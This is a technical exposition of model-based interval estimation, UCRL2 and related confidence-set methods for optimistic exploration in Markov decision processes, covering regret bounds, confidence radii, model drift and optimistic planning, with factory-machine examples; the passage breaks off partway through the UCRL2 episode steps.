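# Model-based interval estimation and optimistic exploration in reinforcement learning: regret bounds and safe learning

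## Markov decision processes, optimism and regret

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program, a robot or a factory machine's controller learns by trial and error. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and enters a new situation. It aims to collect as much reward as it can over time. At the start it does not know what its actions do, so it has to spend some of its time finding out, usually by trying other actions instead of the best one it already knows.

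Model-based interval estimation (MBIE) is an answer to this problem from the 2000s. An MBIE agent counts what followed each of its actions, works out which models of the world are consistent with those counts, and acts as if the most favourable one were true. This is reckless in some worlds, but theorists can prove a limit on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. Understanding what that limit covers requires a few definitions.

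### States, actions and long-run reward

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the current textbook definition. An MDP has S states, A actions available in each state, a reward between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair, and the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. For example, a factory machine that is Good, Slow or Broken is an MDP if its chance of breaking down today depends only on its condition this morning and the speed at which the operator runs it. If hidden wear also affects that chance, the state has to include wear.

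A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "full speed when Good, half speed when Slow, call the mechanic when Broken". This policy is stationary because its choices depend only on the current state. A learning algorithm is also a policy, but its choices depend on everything it has observed so far.

There are two common ways to add up the rewards of a policy. The discounted value of a policy from state s is the expected sum

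V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. As no reward exceeds 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). Some single policy achieves the highest value from every state at once, so it makes sense to speak of the optimal policy and of the optimal value V*(s).

The alternative is the average reward, which is the expected total over T steps divided by T, as T grows without limit. A machine that earns 1 on two days out of three and stands idle on the third averages 2/3, however long its first repair took. Early rewards do not affect this average, whereas discounting gives little weight to distant rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its face value. Auer and Ortner, in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted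 Reinforcement Learning*, consider the discounted problem a bit simpler because only a finite number of steps matters. MBIE uses discounted rewards, while UCRL2, the other main algorithm of this family, uses average rewards.

If the agent's goal is a high average reward over a very long run, it matters a great deal whether it can get back from a bad state, and how fast. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) introduced the UCRL2 algorithm and a measure of this, the diameter D. For each ordered pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average, and D is the largest of these averages. For example, suppose a machine has two states, Working and Down, and the operator can switch it off in one step, but each attempt to restart it takes one step and succeeds with probability 1/20. Its diameter is 20. A few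 hard-to-reach states can make D arbitrarily large. D cannot be very small in a large MDP, however, because a limited number of actions can lead to only so many states in a few steps. Jaksch and colleagues show that with S states and A actions, D is at least log_A S − 3, which is 7 for 1,024 states and two actions.

An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. The two-state machine is communicating, but it would not be if Down meant that the machine was scrapped and could not be restarted. In a communicating MDP, the best achievable average reward, ρ*, is the same from every starting state, so any learner can be compared against it.

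The diameter counts steps, whereas the bias span measures how much reward is lost by starting in a bad state. It is the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under an optimal policy. Suppose the two-state machine earns 1 per step when Working and nothing when Down. Starting from Down then loses 20 on average, the same as the diameter. If the owner can rent out the factory floor for 0.9 per step during the restart attempts, the diameter is still 20, but starting from Down loses only 20 × 0.1 = 2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span never exceeds the diameter, since the agent could always move to the better state and lose at most 1 per step on the way.

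### The highest upper limit

The choice between exploring (acting to gain information) and exploiting (acting on what one already knows) is easiest to see in a problem without states. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) starts with a slot machine with k arms, each of which pays out at random around a fixed mean that the player does not know. The best strategy is to always pull the arm with the highest mean. A player who never stops sampling every arm wastes pulls on bad ones, but one who settles early may choose the wrong arm.

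Suppose two arms have payoffs between 0 and 1. The first has averaged 0.60 over 100 pulls and the second 0.50 over 25. A player who trusts the averages will pull only the first arm from now on and will never learn that the second arm's true mean is, say, 0.70. Interval estimation puts a confidence interval around each average and pulls the arm with the highest upper limit. Standard 95% intervals extend 0.14 either side of the first average and 0.27 either side of the second, so the upper limits are 0.74 and 0.77, and the player pulls the second arm. If that arm continues to average 0.50, its interval shrinks, and after nine more pulls its upper limit falls below the first arm's and the player switches back.

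This rule limits the loss on each pull, provided that every interval contains the true mean of its arm. The best arm's mean is then no higher than its own upper limit, which is no higher than the upper limit of the chosen arm. Since the chosen arm's mean also lies inside its interval, the loss cannot exceed the width of that interval. The loss can therefore be large only when the interval is wide, and in that case the pull adds data about an arm that had little. An arm can be pulled only so many times before its interval becomes narrow.

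The argument depends on the assumption that each interval contains the true mean. If unlucky early rewards push the best arm's whole interval below its true mean, the player may drop that arm and never return to correct the error. Much of the technical work on these algorithms therefore goes into ensuring that, with high probability, all the intervals contain their true means at the same time.

With several states the same problem gets harder, because an action also affects where the agent will be next, and the reward for exploring may lie many steps away. A popular shortcut is to usually take the action that looks best and occasionally take a random one. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, warn that the exploration time of such methods may grow exponentially with the number of states. Suppose the only reward is twenty steps down a corridor, where one of two actions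 moves the agent forward a step and the other sends it back to the entrance. An agent that chooses at random until it first finds the reward needs about two million steps on average, because it must pick the right action twenty times in a row. An agent that treats untried actions as potentially good will instead head for the part of the corridor it hasn't tried.

In a Markov decision process, the unknown transition probabilities take the place of the arm's unknown mean. Suppose an operator has run a machine at full speed 100 times, and 60 runs ended with it Good, 30 with it Slow and 10 with it Broken. Suppose also that the values of these states, meaning the reward still to come from each, are 10, 5 and 0. (In a real problem the agent would have to work these out as well.) Under the observed frequencies, the average value of the next state is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.5. But 100 runs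 do not determine the probabilities exactly. If the true probabilities were 65, 30 and 5%, the average would be 8.0, and if they were 50, 30 and 20%, it would be 6.5. An optimistic agent plans with the highest average consistent with the data, so it assumes that the machine breaks down less often than it has so far. How far this average lies above 7.5 depends on the width of the interval around the observed frequencies.

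Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, named this the "Pangloss assumption", after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that all is for the best. The reasoning is the same as for the slot machine. As long as the true MDP is among the plausible ones, the optimistic model predicts at least as much reward as the true optimum. If the agent earns the predicted reward, it is doing as well as possible. If it keeps earning less, some transition or reward along its path must differ from the model, and the agent is collecting data on it. Auer and Ortner give the same intuition for their own algorithm: an agent that follows a suboptimal policy will eventually notice, and will have learned something about the MDP. This can take a long time, and the proofs bound the number of steps.

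### Two ways of counting mistakes

An agent that has to discover what its actions do will make mistakes, and the literature counts them in two ways. Regret is the reward an optimal policy would have earned over T steps minus what the learner earned. In the average-reward setting Jaksch and colleagues write it as

regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

If the best policy averages 0.8 per step and the learner collects 7,400 in 10,000 steps, its regret is 600. An algorithm whose average reward stays a fixed amount below the optimum has regret proportional to T. A good algorithm's regret should grow more slowly than T, so that the loss per step shrinks towards zero. The benchmark Tρ* is fair because even an agent that knew the MDP perfectly could expect to beat it only by an amount of the order of the diameter, through a favourable starting state.

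The sample complexity of exploration, which Sham Kakade defined in 2003, counts the steps on which the learner makes a mistake instead of measuring reward. Given a tolerance ε, step t is a mistake if the learner's current policy, followed from the current state s_t, is worth less than V*(s_t) − ε. Strehl and Littman call an algorithm PAC-MDP (for "probably approximately correct") if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), and the computation per step does so too. The definition has to allow mistakes at any time, because the agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some states and will err there when it does. The agent also does not need to know that it has finished learning.

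Earlier definitions had separated learning from evaluation more sharply. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter let the learner restart from a fixed state after every trial, so that an early mistake would not spoil the comparison. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh removed the resets and required a near-optimal policy from whatever state the algorithm had reached at the end. They did not require near-optimal discounted reward from the initial state because no learner could achieve it. Discounting gives the most weight to the early steps, when the learner knows least.

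A learner can have low sample complexity but high regret, for two reasons. First, a learner that settles permanently on a suboptimal policy within ε of the best makes no further mistakes by Kakade's count, while its regret grows steadily. Second, regret compares the learner with an optimal policy that follows its own path, through states the learner may never have seen, whereas sample complexity compares the two from the states the learner reaches. Suppose an operator wrecks a good machine in the first week and from then on handles the wreck as well as anyone could. By sample complexity, the mistakes end with the first week, but regret keeps accumulating until the machine is back in order. In a communicating MDP, an agent can restore it in D steps or fewer on average; in other MDPs, that may never happen.

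Jaksch and colleagues give an extreme example with γ = 0. An agent receives a reward of 0.1 for staying in its room and nothing for walking to the room next door, where the reward is 1 per step. Because future rewards have no weight, staying is optimal and the agent makes no mistakes, yet its undiscounted regret is 0.9 per step. The difference in paths remains at any discount factor, and it also affects a third measure, average loss. Strehl and Littman proposed this measure because sample complexity is based on expected values rather than the rewards the agent actually received. The loss at each step is the optimal value of the current state minus the discounted reward the agent goes on to receive, and these losses are averaged over the run. Strehl and Littman prove that few mistakes imply a low average loss. Auer and Ortner reply that a low average loss does not guarantee low total regret,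 because the loss refers only to states the learner visited.

### From slot machines to UCRL2

Leslie Kaelbling developed interval estimation for multi-armed bandits in 1993. *Interval-based Techniques* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes the original form, in which the agent counts each action's successes and trials, computes the upper bound of a confidence interval on its success rate, and takes the action with the highest upper bound. For binary payoffs, the interval is based on the normal distribution, though the exact binomial distribution is better when there are few trials. Marco Wiering and Jürgen Schmidhuber extended the idea to MDPs in 1998. The early extensions to MDPs also used normal-distribution intervals and did well in experiments, but Strehl and Littman point out that they relied on questionable statistical assumptions and lacked formal results.

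Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis showed in 1997 that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T, but their result was asymptotic and left out a term exponential in the number of states. The first algorithms with polynomial bounds on the time to a near-optimal policy were Kearns and Singh's E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), which Auer dates to 1998 in *Online regret in reinforcement learning*, and Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz's R-max of 2002. Until R-max has visited a state often enough for precise estimates, it optimistically assumes that every action there leads to a state of maximum reward, and it makes no use of the data gathered so far.

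MBIE combined the two lines of work, since it uses each observation as it arrives and still has provable guarantees. Strehl and Littman (2004), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, gave the intervals a sounder statistical basis. Their first theoretical analysis followed in 2005, and the full version of 2008 corrected some errors in it. Auer and Ortner published UCRL, the counterpart for average reward, in 2007. Their regret bound assumes that every policy eventually visits every state. UCRL2, which appeared in short form in 2009 and in full in 2010, requires only a finite diameter, meaning that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other.

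## Building confidence sets for unknown transitions

In 100 runs at full speed, the factory machine ended up Good 60 times, Slow 30 times and Broken 10 times. An optimistic agent picks the most favourable probabilities that fit these counts, so it needs an exact rule for which probabilities fit. If the rule admits too wide a range, the agent keeps pursuing outcomes that hardly ever happen, but too narrow a range may exclude the true probabilities.

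### From counts to a radius

After trying an action n times in a state, the agent estimates the probability of each next state by dividing the number of times that state followed by n. In this example, the estimated probabilities p̂ are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent also averages the rewards it received.

Rewards are the easier part, because each state-action pair has only one unknown mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of n independent quantities between 0 and 1, puts the chance that such an average misses its mean by ε or more at no more than 2exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted error δ and solving for ε gives the interval that Strehl and Littman use in MBIE:

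average reward ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

With n = 100 and δ = 0.05 the half-width is 0.136, whatever the distribution of the rewards.

The transition probabilities of a state-action pair are S numbers that sum to 1, so the agent needs a distance between whole distributions. MBIE and UCRL2 both use the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. For example, the distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) lies 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the machine's estimate. Any probability one state gains must be lost by another, so a distance of 0.2 means that 0.1 of probability has moved. Two distributions with no outcome in common are at distance 2, the largest possible. The confidence set is an L1 ball, which contains all distributions within some radius of p̂.

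The radius also comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest gap in the probability they give to any group of next states, such as "Slow or Broken". Leaving out the empty group and the full one, S states form 2^S − 2 groups, which is 6 for the machine. For any one group, the chance that its observed frequency exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/2). The chance that this happens for at least one group is therefore at most (2^S − 2)exp(−nε²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives MBIE's radius:

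√(2[ln(2^S − 2) − ln δ] / n).

For the machine, the radius is √(2(ln 6 + ln 20)/100), about 0.309, so up to 0.155 of probability can shift between outcomes. The ball contains both alternatives considered earlier, 65/30/5 and 50/30/20 per cent, but not 40/40/20, which lies 0.4 away. Halving the radius takes four times as many trials. The radius also grows with the square root of the number of states. With 1,000 possible next states, the radius after 100 trials is 3.7, and a ball of radius 2 or more contains every possible distribution.

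The 2008 paper prints this formula with m, the largest number of trials MBIE uses per pair, in place of n. This must be a misprint, since the proof of a later lemma uses the same formula with n. With m = 1,000, the printed version would give a pair the same narrow ball after one trial as after a thousand, so a single run that ended Good would practically rule out a breakdown.

### Dividing the allowed error

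With a radius of 0.309, one ball has a 5% chance of missing the true transition distribution. But the agent builds a new set after every trial of every state-action pair, and the argument for optimism requires all of these sets to contain the truth at once. Both algorithms therefore use the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. MBIE uses only the first m trials of each pair, so it builds at most SAm balls and SAm reward intervals, and Strehl and Littman give each a failure probability of δ/(2SAm). With three states, two actions and m = 1,000, the failure probability allowed per ball drops from 0.05 to about 0.000004. The radius depends on the logarithm of this probability, so it rises only from 0.309 to 0.53.

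Because of the logarithm, the union bound widens the intervals only moderately, even in much larger models. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) divide a total error probability of 0.0001 among all the unknown transitions of a model. One of their test cases, a drone flying between obstacles, has 86,912 transitions. Even if all of them were unknown, dividing the error probability among them would widen Hoeffding intervals by only 47%.

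UCRL2 has no cap on its data and no last step, so its sets have to cover every step t. With N for the number of trials of a pair, Jaksch and colleagues use √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / (2N)) for rewards and

√(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N)

for transitions. For the machine, with A = 2, t = 1,000 and N = 100, the second radius is 2.18. The ball therefore contains every distribution there is, and it excludes nothing until about the 119th trial.

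Much of this width comes from choices made for convenience. Jaksch and colleagues start from the same inequality as MBIE and allow an error probability of δ/(20SAt⁷) for each possible count of each pair, which gives a radius of 1.08 in the example. They then replace the expression with a simpler, larger one, which doubles the radius. The allowed error probabilities are also smaller than δ requires. The chance that any set fails at step t is below δ/(15t⁶), and these chances sum to less than 7% of δ over all steps. The regret proof uses this strictness because it counts a failure at step t as losing up to t steps' worth of reward.

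Because the formula includes ln t, the radius grows again when the agent stops trying an action. If the agent stops after 119 trials, the radius reaches 2.53 by step 1,000,000 and every distribution is plausible once more, so unlucky early results cannot rule out an action permanently. MBIE's sets depend only on n and never widen, so MBIE relies entirely on the high probability that no set excludes the true distribution.

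### Balls, boxes and intervals

Both algorithms build a separate set of distributions for each state-action pair and allow every combination of their members, which makes the resulting set of models "rectangular". Rectangular sets make planning much easier because the planner can choose the most favourable distribution for each pair separately. They are also larger than the evidence warrants. They include models in which every pair's distribution lies at the edge of its ball, which would require large estimation errors for every pair at once. They also include models with a gale over one square and calm over the next, even though the same wind pushes the drone wherever it flies. When several transitions share a parameter, Schnitzer and colleagues pool the counts for those transitions, which narrows all their intervals.

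Researchers in formal verification compute whether a system meets a specification such as "reach the target without a collision". They usually give each transition probability its own interval, and an MDP with such intervals is called an interval MDP. In the machine example, using intervals initially changes nothing. If the agent divides the 5% error over three Hoeffding intervals, each has a half-width of 0.155, and with three next states the resulting set is exactly the L1 ball of radius 0.309.

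With more next states, the L1 ball and the separate intervals contain different distributions. Suppose 100 trials led ten times to each of ten states. The L1 ball has a radius of 0.45, so a single probability can move by up to 0.22. Separate intervals limit that move to 0.17 but do little to limit the total change. They allow a distribution in which six of the ten states never occur and the other four have a probability of 0.25 each, which is an L1 distance of 1.2 from the observed frequencies. Intervals are better when one particular transition matters, such as the one to Broken, and the ball is better when an action's value depends on many next states at once. Strehl and Littman note that their bound on mistakes requires the ball.

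Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, a probability of one half. Three other constructions use the fact that a less likely event, such as a breakdown that happens one time in ten, has a lower variance.

Empirical Bernstein intervals use the observed variance V instead of the worst-case variance. A common version has half-width √(2V ln(4/δ)/n) + 7 ln(4/δ)/(3(n − 1)). The first term is smaller than Hoeffding's half-width when V is small, but the second term dominates when n is small. For the breakdown probability, this interval becomes narrower than Hoeffding's only after about 530 runs.

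Kullback-Leibler (KL) intervals measure how surprising the observed frequency would be if the true probability were q. They keep every q for which

p̂ ln(p̂/q) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − q)) ≤ ln(2/δ)/n.

KL-based confidence intervals for individual transition probabilities are never wider than Hoeffding intervals with the same error probability, and they never include q = 0 for an outcome that has occurred. The L1 ball, in contrast, contains the distribution (0.7, 0.3, 0), which gives a breakdown zero probability even though the machine has broken down ten times. A KL ball applies the same idea as the KL-based intervals to the whole distribution. Strehl and Littman suggest bounds of this kind as a possible improvement on their own. The disadvantage is that the interval endpoints have no simple formula, so the agent has to find them numerically.

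Schnitzer and colleagues use the Wilson score interval with a continuity correction, which is designed for counts of successes. The table compares the plausible range for the machine's breakdown probability under each construction, with the 5% error split across the three outcomes.

| Construction | 10 breakdowns in 100 runs | 1,000 in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball or Hoeffding intervals | 0 to 25.5% | 8.5 to 11.5% |
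| Empirical Bernstein | 0 to 32.9% | 8.9 to 11.1% |
| Kullback-Leibler | 3.2 to 21.7% | 9.1 to 11.0% |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 4.5 to 20.1% | 9.3 to 10.7% |

The Wilson interval is the narrowest. Schnitzer and colleagues treat its coverage as guaranteed, but it relies on a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, whereas the other three use inequalities that hold for every n. The Clopper-Pearson interval gives a strict guarantee because it comes from the exact binomial distribution, and it is about as wide as the Wilson interval in this example.

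Work on interval MDPs usually also takes the set of possible transitions as known. Schnitzer and colleagues fix the probability of impossible transitions at zero and keep every other interval above zero. UCRL2 has no such information, so its confidence ball always allows a small probability of reaching states the agent has never seen. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that if a state is unreachable, UCRL2 keeps assuming a small chance of reaching it and a maximal reward there, so it fails to find the optimal policy.

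*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) tests Hoeffding intervals against UCRL2's sets. On one task, a chain of 30 states in which a failed move sends the agent back to the start, unlucky estimates led both methods to bad policies for a time. The Hoeffding method recovered within about 100 trajectories, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000. UCRL2's wide radii probably explain part of this difference, but the comparison may not be fair. As printed, the paper divides the width of each interval by the number of transitions, when it should divide the permitted error probability. Intervals built that way get narrower as the model grows, and the stated guarantee does not cover them.

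### Data from an agent that chooses its own trials

Hoeffding's inequality assumes a fixed number of independent samples, but an agent collects its samples along a single path, and its earlier results affect how many it gets.

Strehl and Littman illustrate the problem with a three-state example. The first state always leads to the second. The second leads back to the first or on to the third with equal probability, and the agent cannot leave the third. If the agent has visited the second state ten times, the first nine visits must all have led back to the first, since otherwise there would have been no tenth. The estimated probability of going back is therefore 0.9 or 1, although the true probability is 0.5.

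The inequality still holds because such histories are rare. The agent reaches the second state ten times in only one case out of 512, while ten independent coin tosses give nine or more heads about once in 93. Strehl and Littman prove that, in general, any particular sequence of outcomes is at most as likely in the agent's data as in the same number of independent draws. An upper limit on the chance of a misleading sequence in independent samples therefore also holds for the agent's data. The rule doesn't apply to data selected afterwards, for instance by discarding all the short histories.

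An agent that drops an action after a few bad results is left with an unrepresentative sample of that action's outcomes. More generally, an interval with 95% coverage at a fixed number of trials has lower coverage if the agent checks it after every trial and acts on the result. Both algorithms therefore divide the permitted error probability among all possible trial counts as well as among the state-action pairs.

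### When the true model is outside the set

All these guarantees assume that each state-action pair has fixed transition probabilities. If these probabilities vary, the true model can lie outside the confidence set however carefully the agent chose the radius, and more data may not help.

Suppose that after 100 runs a bearing wears out and the machine's true probabilities change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). The new distribution lies 0.6 from the estimate, almost twice the radius of 0.309. Further runs pull the estimate towards the new values, but they also shrink the ball. On average, the ball does not contain the true distribution again until 276 runs after the change. If the agent had made 1,000 runs before the bearing wore out, this would take about 36,600 runs. A long record under the old conditions makes the agent confident in a mixture of the old and new probabilities that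 never described the machine.

The agent can detect drift by counting early and late runs separately. If it builds one confidence ball from the 100 old runs and another from the new ones, the two balls no longer overlap after about 114 new runs, which would be unlikely if the transition probabilities had not changed. This check only works for actions the agent still takes, so it cannot detect that an abandoned action has become better.

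The simplest way to handle an MDP that changes over time is to discard old data. Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 at steps i³/ℓ², rounded up, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where ℓ is the number of periods within which the MDP stays fixed. With two periods, the restarts come at steps 1, 2, 7, 16, 32 and so on. Regret over T steps then grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, as long as the diameter stays bounded. The schedule requires knowing ℓ in advance.

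Suilen and colleagues let old data fade instead. Their "linearly updating intervals" treat the current interval as if it came from w earlier trials. When N new trials bring k breakdowns, each bound moves to

(w × old bound + k) / (w + N).

If the new frequencies fall outside the old intervals, the method uses a smaller w, which gives the new data more weight. A cap on w keeps old data from outweighing new data. For example, if w is 10, or 5 in a conflict, and the interval starts out almost as wide as possible, the machine's first 100 runs give a breakdown probability between 9.1 and 18.2%. Another 100 runs with 40 breakdowns move the interval to between 38.5 and 39.0%. The interval adapts quickly, but it excludes 40%, the breakdown frequency in the new runs. These intervals have no stated probability of containing the true value.

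In a test on the chain task, Suilen and colleagues swapped the transition probabilities after 100 to 100,000 trajectories. Only the capped intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the swap, while UCRL2 and simple point estimates did not. The agent took actions other than the optimistic one a fifth of the time, so it kept collecting data on actions it would otherwise have dropped. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals, reasoning that their guarantee is meaningless once the distribution changes.

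When the agent treats different states as one, the error is harder to notice because the overall frequencies can look stable. Suppose a machine listed as Good is freshly serviced three times out of four and overdue for service otherwise. Its chance of breaking down is 5% when freshly serviced and 25% when overdue. The agent sees only "Good" and records a breakdown rate of 10%. After 10,000 runs, its confidence ball allows rates from 8.5% to 11.5%, which excludes both true values, and further runs shrink the ball around the same wrong estimate.

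Splitting the runs by what happened beforehand reveals an incomplete state description, even if splitting them by date shows nothing. In a true MDP, the breakdown rate in a given state doesn't depend on earlier events, so a clear difference between runs soon after a service and runs long after one means that the state description lacks something. An incomplete state description can also look like drift. If the agent starts to service the machine less often, more of the runs come long after a service, and the recorded breakdown rate changes although the machine behaves as before.

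The wind in the drone example is a hidden condition of this kind, and transition estimates pooled over calm and stormy days would be accurate for neither. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore learn a separate interval MDP for each sampled set of conditions, then merge them by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each transition. They choose a policy for the worst case within the merged intervals and check it on 300 further sets of conditions. For the drone, they certify with 99% confidence that the chance of a safe arrival is at least 0.71 in all but 2.7% of new conditions. In their tests, the chance was below 0.71 in 0.3% of conditions. The guarantee holds only if new conditions come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a certificate based only on summer winds would not cover winter.

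## Planning with the most favourable plausible model

An optimistic agent has to find the combination of model and policy with the highest expected reward. It cannot try every combination, because even after 100 runs at full speed the factory machine's confidence set contains infinitely many distributions, and a complete model needs one for every state-action pair. But the agent can choose the distribution for each pair separately, so it can treat this as part of choosing an action. "Run at full speed" becomes a family of actions, each of the form "run at full speed and have the machine respond in this way". The agent can then look for the best one with the usual planning methods for a single MDP.

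### The optimistic equation

If the agent knew the MDP, the value of an action would be its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the transition probabilities. This is the Bellman equation. MBIE replaces the reward with the top of its confidence interval, and the transition probabilities with the most favourable distribution p in the confidence ball. In simplified notation, Strehl and Littman solve

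Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + ε_R + γ max_p Σ p(s′)V(s′).

Here Q(s, a) is the optimistic value of taking action a in state s, R̂(s, a) is the average observed reward, ε_R is the half-width of the reward interval, and V(s′) is the highest Q value in the next state s′. An action the agent has never tried in a state gets the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The agent always takes the action with the highest Q value.

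Since V on the right-hand side is also optimistic, an untried action can affect the agent's choices from far away. With γ = 0.9, the action is valued at 10 in the state where it is available and at 10 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.2, from twenty steps away. An agent twenty steps down a corridor from an untried action will therefore walk to it unless it expects more than 1.2 elsewhere.

The equation defines Q in terms of itself, so the agent solves it by value iteration. It starts with a guess for every Q value, computes the right-hand side, takes the result as its new guess, and repeats. This converges because every round brings any two guesses closer together. If two tables of Q values differ by at most d in any entry, the average next-state value under any one distribution also differs by at most d. The maximum over distributions differs by at most d too, because the best distribution for one table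 is also available for the other, where its average is at most d lower. Discounting then shrinks the difference to at most γd.

Each round of planning shrinks the gap between any two value tables by at least the factor γ, including the gap between the current table and the exact solution. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 falls below 0.1 after 44 rounds. MBIE starts every state-action pair at the highest possible value, so its estimates are not too low even if planning stops early, provided the confidence sets contain the true model.

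### Moving probability to the best state

The only addition to ordinary value iteration is the maximum over distributions. Strehl and Littman compute it by starting from the observed frequencies and adding half the radius to the probability of the next state with the highest value. They then remove the same amount from the state with the lowest value, moving to the next lowest whenever a state's probability reaches zero. This gives the maximum because moving probability raises the expected value in proportion to the difference in value between the two states, and each move uses the largest difference available.

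For the machine, half the radius is 0.155. The agent adds this to the probability of Good, taking the whole 0.10 from Broken and the remaining 0.055 from Slow. The distribution changes from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to about (0.755, 0.245, 0), and the average value of the next state rises from 7.5 to about 8.77.

The agent thus plans as if the machine could not break down, although it has seen ten breakdowns. If one run in ten continues to end in a breakdown, the optimistic model keeps the breakdown probability at zero until about 240 runs, when half the radius falls below 0.10. That calculation allows a 5% chance of error for a single ball. If MBIE divides the error among all its sets, with m = 1,000, the probability stays at zero for about 710 runs. With UCRL2's wider radius, it stays at zero for about 14,700 runs, including nearly 1,500 breakdowns, even if the agent takes no other action.

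This can change which action the agent takes. Suppose the operator has also run the machine at half speed 1,000 times, and 65% of those runs ended Good, 30% Slow and 5% Broken. The average next-state value is 8.0, so if both speeds earn the same immediate reward, half speed has the higher estimated value. But the optimistic values are 8.49 for half speed and 8.77 for full speed, so the agent chooses full speed. If the observed frequencies stay the same, the agent runs the machine at full speed about 145 more times, with 14 or 15 more breakdowns, before it switches to half speed.

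Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, object that the L1 ball can produce a model that contradicts the observations in this way. They use a KL ball instead, where the most favourable distribution gives each observed next state a probability proportional to p̂(s′)/(ν − V(s′)). The number ν lies above all the values, and the agent finds it numerically in a few steps. States with low values lose probability, but none that the agent has observed drops to zero. With a KL radius of 0.048, small enough for the KL ball to fit inside the machine's L1 ball, the result is about (0.736, 0.214, 0.050), with an average value of 8.43. The optimistic model halves the breakdown rate instead of removing it. (The radius in their regret bound is wider.)

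Their second objection is that the L1 step always adds half the radius to the best state's probability, no matter how often the agent has tried the action without reaching that state. The KL step weighs the value of an unseen state against the evidence that it can't be reached. Suppose the machine had a fourth possible state that no run has produced. At the same radii as before, the L1 step would give it a probability of 0.155 as long as it had the highest value. The KL step would give it a probability of about 0.04 if its value were 30 and zero if its value were 12.

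Filippi and colleagues also point out that a small change in the estimates can produce a very different L1 model. If Good and Slow have nearly the same value, a slight change in the estimates can reverse their order, which moves about 0.21 of probability from one to the other. I expect this to matter less than the other two problems, because the action's value hardly changes when the two states are worth nearly the same.

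### A bonus in place of a confidence ball

Strehl and Littman also propose a simpler algorithm, MBIE-EB (for "exploration bonus"). It plans with the observed frequencies p̂ as they stand and adds a bonus to the reward of each pair, which shrinks with the number of trials n:

Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V(s′) + β/√n.

This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with altered rewards, so any standard MDP solver can solve it. Strehl and Littman's guarantee sets β to √(ln(2SAm/δ)/2)/(1 − γ). For the machine, with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, β is 24.9 and the bonus after 100 runs is about 2.5. With the same total error probability, MBIE adds about 1.9, with 0.26 from the reward interval and the rest from the transitions.

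MBIE-EB's bonus does not depend on where the action leads. If Good, Slow and Broken were all worth the same, MBIE would add only the 0.26, because moving probability between equally valuable states does not raise the action's estimated value. MBIE-EB would still add 2.5 and so explore the action for longer. Strehl and Littman suspect that MBIE-EB learns slightly more slowly than MBIE, though they do not settle which is better in practice.

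With many states the order can reverse. Suppose the machine belongs to a factory model with 1,000 states and has shown the same frequencies over 1,000 runs. MBIE's ball is still wide enough to make Good certain, which adds about 2.3 to the action's value, while MBIE-EB's bonus adds less than 1. MBIE adds more because its ball has to cover estimation errors for any values the next states might have, whereas the bonus only has to cover the error in one average, taken over the true optimal values.

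The bonus can be too large when n is small. After one trial it is the full 24.9, although no action can be worth more than 10 when γ = 0.9. Without a cap at 10, the agent would prefer an action it has tried once to one it has never tried.

MBIE-EB also needs less computation than MBIE because it skips the step that moves probability between next states. Each round of value iteration takes on the order of S²A operations in both algorithms, since they go through every state-action pair and its possible next states. Strehl and Littman's version of MBIE also sorts the next states by value for each pair, which multiplies the work by about ln S. Jaksch and colleagues instead sort all the states once per round, which reduces the difference to a constant factor.

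Both algorithms plan again whenever their model changes. Since they use only the first m trials of each state-action pair, this happens at most SAm times, or 6,000 times for a machine with three states, two actions and m = 1,000. After that, they choose each action by looking up the one with the highest value.

### UCRL2 and extended value iteration

UCRL2 uses the same step to maximise the average reward. It divides time into episodes and follows one policy throughout each of them. An episode runs as follows:

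1. Record the current step t, and compute the observed frequencies and average rewards from all the data so far.
2. Build the confidence sets around them.
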